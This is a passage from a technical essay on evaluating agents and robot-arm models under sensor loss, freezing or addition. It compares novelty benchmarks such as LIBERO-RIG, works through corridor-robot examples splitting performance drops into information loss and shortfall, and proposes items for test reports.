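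Some of these changes to the world alter the observations as a side effect. One of the agents' sensors reports distances in eight directions for each entity, so adding an axe to the world also adds eight numbers to the agent's input. A tester then cannot separate the effect of the axe from the effect of the new readings.

*NovGrid* (2022) divides novelties into those that affect objects and those that affect what the agent's actions do. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) illustrates the same software with a door that starts to need a blue key instead of a yellow one, and lava that becomes safe to walk on. It describes the novelties as "not directly observable", meaning that the agent has to discover the new rule by experience, but the agent can still see the door and the lava as well as before.

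In *NovelCraft* (2022), the novelties are objects such as fences and jukeboxes that researchers insert into the world. The dataset contains the agent's images and a record of every object, including those out of view. A researcher could therefore degrade the images and still know the true state, but the benchmark's novelties do not include degraded images.

Benchmarks for robot arms do change observations. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five earlier benchmarks and finds that three move a fixed camera. It adds disturbances to the camera on the robot's wrist and to the arm's readings of its own position, which none of the five includes.

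| Benchmark | Changes to the world | Changes to observations alone |
|---|---|---|
| NovelGym | layout, objects, recipes, actions, dynamics, costs | none |
| *NovGrid* | objects and the effects of actions | none |
| *NovelCraft* | inserted objects | none |
| the PDDL+ generator of Dannenhauer and colleagues | 24 kinds of edit | none |
| LIBERO-Plus | object layout, lighting, the arm's starting pose | camera position and optics, image noise |
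| LIBERO-RIG | motion control, robot base, table, gripper | camera position and optics, noise in the arm's reported pose |
| MAIL-Bench | none | cameras that cut out |

A generator that works in plain language isn't limited to a fixed list of edits. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tests terminal agents, which work on a computer through typed commands. Its prompt asks a language model to propose changes to a task's files that preserve the objective. The model could propose removing the agent's permission to read a log file, which would leave the file in place but hide its contents. The tests include changes of this kind only if the model happens to propose them, so a tester would have to count them afterwards.

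### Relevance, noticeability and controllability

A generator of sensor changes also needs a way to discard pointless ones. Dannenhauer and colleagues define three conditions that make a change worth learning about. In the simplified notation below, σ is the original environment, σ′ is the modified one, and EPP(π, σ) is the expected performance of policy π in σ from a given starting state.

| Condition | Formula |
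|---|---|
| relevant | EPP(π, σ) ≠ EPP(π, σ′) for some policy π |
| noticeable | Pr(T given π, σ′) > 1 − ε and Pr(T given π, σ) < ε, for some policy π and some set T of equally long histories |
| controllable | EPP(π\*, σ′) < EPP(π′, σ′) for some policy π′, where π\* is the best policy in σ |

A history is a sequence of actions and observations, and ε is a small probability. A change is noticeable if some policy almost always produces a history in T after the change and almost never does before it.

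The published formula for controllability contains two mistakes. One line should establish that π\* is the best policy, but it compares a policy with itself. The formula also uses ≤ instead of <, which would make every change controllable, because π′ could be π\* itself. The accompanying text requires π′ to perform better, as in the table above.

The corridor with a charging dock in cell 2 shows how these conditions apply to sensors. Performance is the number of steps to the dock, and fewer is better. A robot that detects its cell averages 1.5 steps. Suppose its policy is to go right whenever it has no reading.

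| | Cell sensor lost (returns nothing) | Cell sensor frozen (always returns "cell 1") | Cell sensor gained (added to a distance sensor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| relevant | yes, the robot never docks from cells 3 and 4 | yes, for the same reason | yes, for a policy that uses the new readings |
| noticeable | yes, at the first missing reading | yes, when a move fails to change the reading | yes, at the first new reading |
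| controllable | yes, another policy docks in 2.75 steps on average | yes, the same policy ignores the reading | yes, the average can fall from 2.25 to 1.5 |

A change is relevant if it makes at least one policy perform differently, so the definition is easy to satisfy. If one of a rover's two identical thermometers breaks, the change is relevant because a foolish policy might stop the rover whenever that thermometer returns nothing. To find out whether a particular agent depends on a sensor, a tester has to run that agent.

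A change can take several observations to become noticeable. If tall buildings already block the rover's GPS one time in twenty, a single "no fix" has a probability of 0.05 with a working receiver. That is above ε = 0.01, so one is not enough. Two in a row have a probability of 0.05² = 0.0025, which is below ε, so they are enough.

A particular agent can still miss a noticeable change. Suppose the corridor robot starts in cell 1 with its sensor frozen at "cell 1". It goes right and docks, as it would with a working sensor. It could have discovered the fault by going left first, since a working sensor would then have read "cell 0", but this would have taken two extra steps.

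Controllability depends on what the old policy does when a reading is missing. Two policies can be equally good in the original environment, where the reading is never missing, and still respond differently to its loss. A tester therefore has to specify how the old policy responds before applying the condition.

The condition also excludes some important sensor losses. Suppose the robot must announce its distance from the dock before moving, and its distance sensor fails. If the old policy answers "1" when it has no reading, it is right half the time, and no other policy can do better. The change is therefore not controllable, and a generator that keeps only learnable changes would discard it. Discarding it does little harm to a test of learning, but the robot's owner would want to know that accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent.

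Dannenhauer and colleagues tested only one of the three conditions, relevance, in their experiment with 136 changes. They noted that every change in a fully observable domain is noticeable anyway. But a sensor loss can remove full observability, so a tester could not assume that every change is noticeable.

Their test of relevance was also closer to a test of controllability, because it compared two plans under the modified rules, whereas the formula for relevance compares one policy in both environments. When a robot loses a sensor, the formula measures whether the old policy performs worse, while their test measures whether a new policy would help.

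### Dividing up a drop in performance

When an agent does worse after losing a sensor, some of the drop may be unavoidable. Call the increase in the best achievable cost the information loss, and the gap between an agent's cost and the best achievable cost its shortfall. Then

cost after − cost before = information loss + shortfall after − shortfall before

If the agent was already performing as well as possible before the change, the last term is zero.

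Suppose the corridor robot averages 1.5 steps with its cell sensor, which is then replaced by a distance sensor. The robot ignores the distance readings, goes right once and left twice, and then keeps going right. It takes 5, 1, 3 and 3 steps from cells 0, 1, 3 and 4, for an average of 3. The best policy with a distance sensor averages 2.25. Of the 1.5-step increase, 0.75 is due to information loss and 0.75 is due to the robot's policy being worse than the best one.

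With only a distance sensor, a robot without memory averages 5 steps at best. Its information loss is still 0.75 steps, so its shortfall is 2.75. But if a tester compares it only with other robots that have no memory, the shortfall disappears and the whole increase of 3.5 steps counts as information loss. The tester therefore has to state which set of policies the best one was chosen from.

The same calculation can show when a robot fails to benefit from a new sensor. If a robot with a distance sensor averages 2.25 steps, gains a cell sensor and ignores it, its average stays the same, but the best achievable average falls to 1.5, so the robot now has a shortfall of 0.75. Boult and colleagues classify cases like this as ignored novelty, in which the world or the observation is new but the agent does not register it as new.

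Shortfall is close to Boult and colleagues' observation regret. Reporting information loss separately lets testers keep sensor failures in the evaluation, even when observation regret and world regret differ widely.

### Estimating the best achievable performance

The corridor is small enough to solve by hand, but most environments are not. No algorithm works for every POMDP, which follows from the result that Konsta and colleagues rely on in their undecidability proof, though testers can still put bounds on the answer.

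The new best cannot beat the old best, because losing a sensor can never improve the best achievable performance. It must also be at least as good as any policy trained with the reduced sensor set. Suppose a tester does not know that the new best is 2.25 steps, and training produces a robot that averages 2.5 steps because it pushes against the wall twice before turning back. Since the old best is 1.5 steps, the new best must lie between 1.5 and 2.5. For the robot that averages 3 steps, the information loss is therefore between 0 and 1 step, and the shortfall is between 0.5 and 1.5 steps.

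Goel and colleagues collect figures that could serve this purpose: success rates before a change, immediately after it, and once the agent has had time to adapt. In one test, they surrounded the trees with fences, and one learning agent's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero. After about 700,000 further training steps, it reached 92 percent. An agent could therefore succeed at least 92 percent of the time despite the fences, so almost all of the initial drop was shortfall. The researchers note that the agents might have done better with more training.

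A reference policy should also be trained with the same advance information about sensor failures as the controller being tested. A controller trained for one known set of missing sensors, like the specialized one in the tokamak simulations, may be an impossible standard for a controller that must handle any failure.

### Hardware changes in LIBERO-RIG

Cui and colleagues check only whether each test has any solution, which is a weaker check. Their benchmark keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's hardware and setup, in eleven ways with five levels of severity each. Ten of the changes apply to all four groups of ten tasks, and one applies to only two groups, which makes 210 conditions. They ran nine models on a simulated robot arm, with 500 attempts per condition, and did not tell the models about the faults.

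The eight models that attempted all the tasks had an average success rate of 93.2 percent with the normal setup. It fell to 91.4 percent at the mildest level, 76.7 percent at the middle one and 50.9 percent at the most severe.

The benchmark calls a fault observable if it changes the camera images when the arm and objects stay in the same position, and latent if it does not. Worn or oversized gripper pads fall in between because only the wrist camera can see them up close. This classification does not separate sensing faults from motion faults, as the table shows. The last column gives average success at the middle severity.

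| Change | Class in LIBERO-RIG | What changes in POMDP terms | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| scene camera moved | observable | observation function | 44.8% |
| scene camera rotated | observable | observation function | 59.6% |
| robot base moved | observable | physical layout | 69.2% |
| commands rotated | latent | effects of actions | 75.2% |
| scene camera's field of view | observable | observation function | 77.7% |
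| control rate | latent | timing of actions and observations | 78.6% |
| table height | observable | physical layout | 84.6% |
| gripper pads | weakly observable | effects of actions | 84.6% |
| wrist camera moved | observable | observation function | 89.0% |
| strength of commands | latent | effects of actions | 90.8% |
| noise in the arm's reported pose | latent | observation function | 93.1% |

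Five of the eleven are observability changes, including the most and least harmful. None removes a sensor. The rotated commands represent a calibration error between camera and arm, which an engineer might regard as a sensing fault, but the benchmark implements it by rotating the arm's movements.

Noise in the reported pose had almost no effect because most of the models barely use that input. Two of the models never receive it, and Cui and colleagues write that these models' unchanged scores are "not robustness". X-VLA does use the reported pose, and its score fell from 97.6 to 77.7 percent at the highest severity. In a separate test with OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers corrupted the reported pose completely, including by freezing it, and success did not fall.

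A real fault could reduce performance more, because the robot's motor controller also relies on the arm's position. When Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of noise to the controller's own estimate, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 47 percent of attempts, compared with 96 percent when only the policy's input was noisy. Test reports therefore need to specify which parts of the robot receive the faulty reading.

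The results also show that a benchmark that moves only the scene camera can make training look more general than it is. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but additional training with moved scene cameras and other visual changes. When the scene camera moved, OFT-Plus succeeded 78.7 percent of the time, averaged over all severities, compared with 59.0 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. When the wrist camera moved, OFT-Plus succeeded 72.3 percent of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 73.0 percent.

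### What a solvability check establishes

For each condition, Cui and colleagues looked for either a controller that knew about the fault and could still do the task, or at least one model that succeeded. For rotated commands, they replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation. These replays succeeded about as often as replays in the normal setup.

Cui and colleagues checked changes to the control rate, the base and the table with a scripted controller that followed a demonstrated path while reading the arm's true position. The controller failed to meet their standard in 30 cases. In 29 of these, at least one model reached 30 percent or more of its normal success rate, and in the other, four models succeeded 20 times in total. The failures therefore mostly showed the limits of the scripted controller, so every condition stayed in the score. Dropping the unconfirmed ones would have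 raised the averages and favoured the less robust models.

Moving a camera can put an object out of view, even though the physics stays the same. The researchers replayed a demonstration under each camera change and checked whether the objects that mattered for the goal were visible. In 5 percent of the attempts with camera changes, at least one of these objects was almost never visible to the altered camera.

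These checks can identify unfair tests, but they do not give the best achievable score. In the corridor, a controller that knows its cell always docks within two steps. This proves that the dock is reachable, but not that a robot with a distance sensor can average 2.25 steps.

Another model's score gives a more informative bound on the best achievable success rate. When the scene camera was moved at the fourth level of severity in one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 95.2 to 23.2 percent, even though the objects stayed in view. Cosmos Policy, which uses the same cameras and also receives the arm's pose, succeeded 68.2 percent of the time. The best achievable rate was therefore at least about 68 percent, and OpenVLA-OFT fell short of it by at least 45 percentage points. OFT-Plus reached 59.4 percent, so training the same network differently could recover about 36 of those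 points.

These comparisons are somewhat uncertain because each group contains only ten tasks. All the tests also took place in simulation, with one kind of change at a time.

### Comparing agents with different sensors

Removing GPS from every rover harms only the rovers that use it. A rover that navigates by landmarks will perform as before, even if it would do badly without its camera.

There are good reasons to make the same physical change to every agent. GPS jamming affects a whole street, so a buyer choosing a rover for that street should credit one that does not need GPS. Other laboratories can also reproduce the test without knowing how each agent works. Molineaux and colleagues designed their language for such comparisons.

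The results can be misleading as a measure of how well an agent handles lost information. NORA, one of the models in LIBERO-RIG, has no wrist-camera input. With the normal setup, NORA succeeded 83.8 percent of the time and π0.5 96.9 percent. When the wrist camera moved, averaged over the five severities, NORA succeeded 84.0 percent of the time and π0.5 67.4 percent. NORA did better because it doesn't use the wrist camera. When the scene camera, the only one NORA uses, was moved, NORA's success rate fell to 11.6 percent and π0.5's fell to 74.2 percent.

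Goel and colleagues argue that comparisons should control for differences in what agents know and perceive. For sensors, a tester could do this by removing an equally important source of information from each agent, but it is hard to decide which sources are equally important.

Counting bits is not enough, because two sensors can provide the same number of bits but help the robot by different amounts. In the corridor, the side sensor and the distance sensor each provide one bit of information about the starting cell, but the best average is 1.5 steps with the side sensor and 2.25 with the distance sensor. It makes more sense to match the information loss as defined above, in steps or in successful deliveries. The tester then needs to estimate the best achievable performance for each set of sensors, and the match holds only for the task used in the estimate.

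The two approaches measure different things, so a tester with enough time could report both. A tester who applies the same physical change to each machine learns which one to use where GPS may fail. Matching how much information each agent loses shows which agent makes better use of what remains.

### Does anyone need more than the total?

A buyer choosing between two finished delivery rovers should compare the share of parcels each delivers after its GPS fails, not how much that share drops or how a tester classifies the failed deliveries. A rover that falls from 60 to 55 percent has a smaller drop than one that falls from 97 to 85 percent, but it delivers fewer parcels.

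The division matters when someone can still change the robot. The corridor robot that averages 3 steps could save up to 0.75 steps with better software, but saving more would require a sensor that provides more useful information. An engineer who knows only that the average rose by 1.5 steps might spend months retraining the robot to reach a target its current sensors make impossible, or buy a new sensor when a few lines of code would have been enough.

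The purpose of a test also determines which faults belong in it. In a pilot study, Cui and colleagues found that delaying the arm's commands by 400 milliseconds cut one model's success rate from 97 to 1 percent. They left delays out of the final score because engineers can fix the problem without changing the model, by having the robot wait for the arm to settle before it plans again. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an unmodified robot in a factory would still fail 99 percent of the time with that delay.

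### What a test report should state

The following list is a proposal based on these examples, not a standard from the cited researchers. The example describes an imaginary test of the delivery rover.

| Item | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the channel changed | a faulty reading may reach the policy, the motor controller or both | GPS position, for both the route planner and the motor controller; the camera and wheel sensors still work |
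| how the absence was delivered | a zero, a repeated value and a "missing" flag can produce different behaviour | "no fix" in place of the coordinates |
| when it happened | an agent with memory may already have the information it needs | from 40 percent of the way through the route until the end |
| whether the agent was told | an agent that has to discover a fault may act on false readings first | the agent had a description of the "no fix" signal but no warning of the failure |
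| the reference performance | without it, information loss and shortfall are indistinguishable | a policy with memory, trained without GPS, delivered 82 of 100 parcels; the tested policy delivered 70, down from 95 |

If the receiver returned false positions instead of nothing, the report should give the size and pattern of the error. If the robot gained a sensor, the report should state whether the agent had an input for the new readings and whether it had any chance to train with them.

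In the example, the total drop is 25 parcels. The reference policy shows that at least 12 of the 30 undelivered parcels were avoidable without GPS. The reference may not be the best possible policy, so the number of avoidable failures could be higher.
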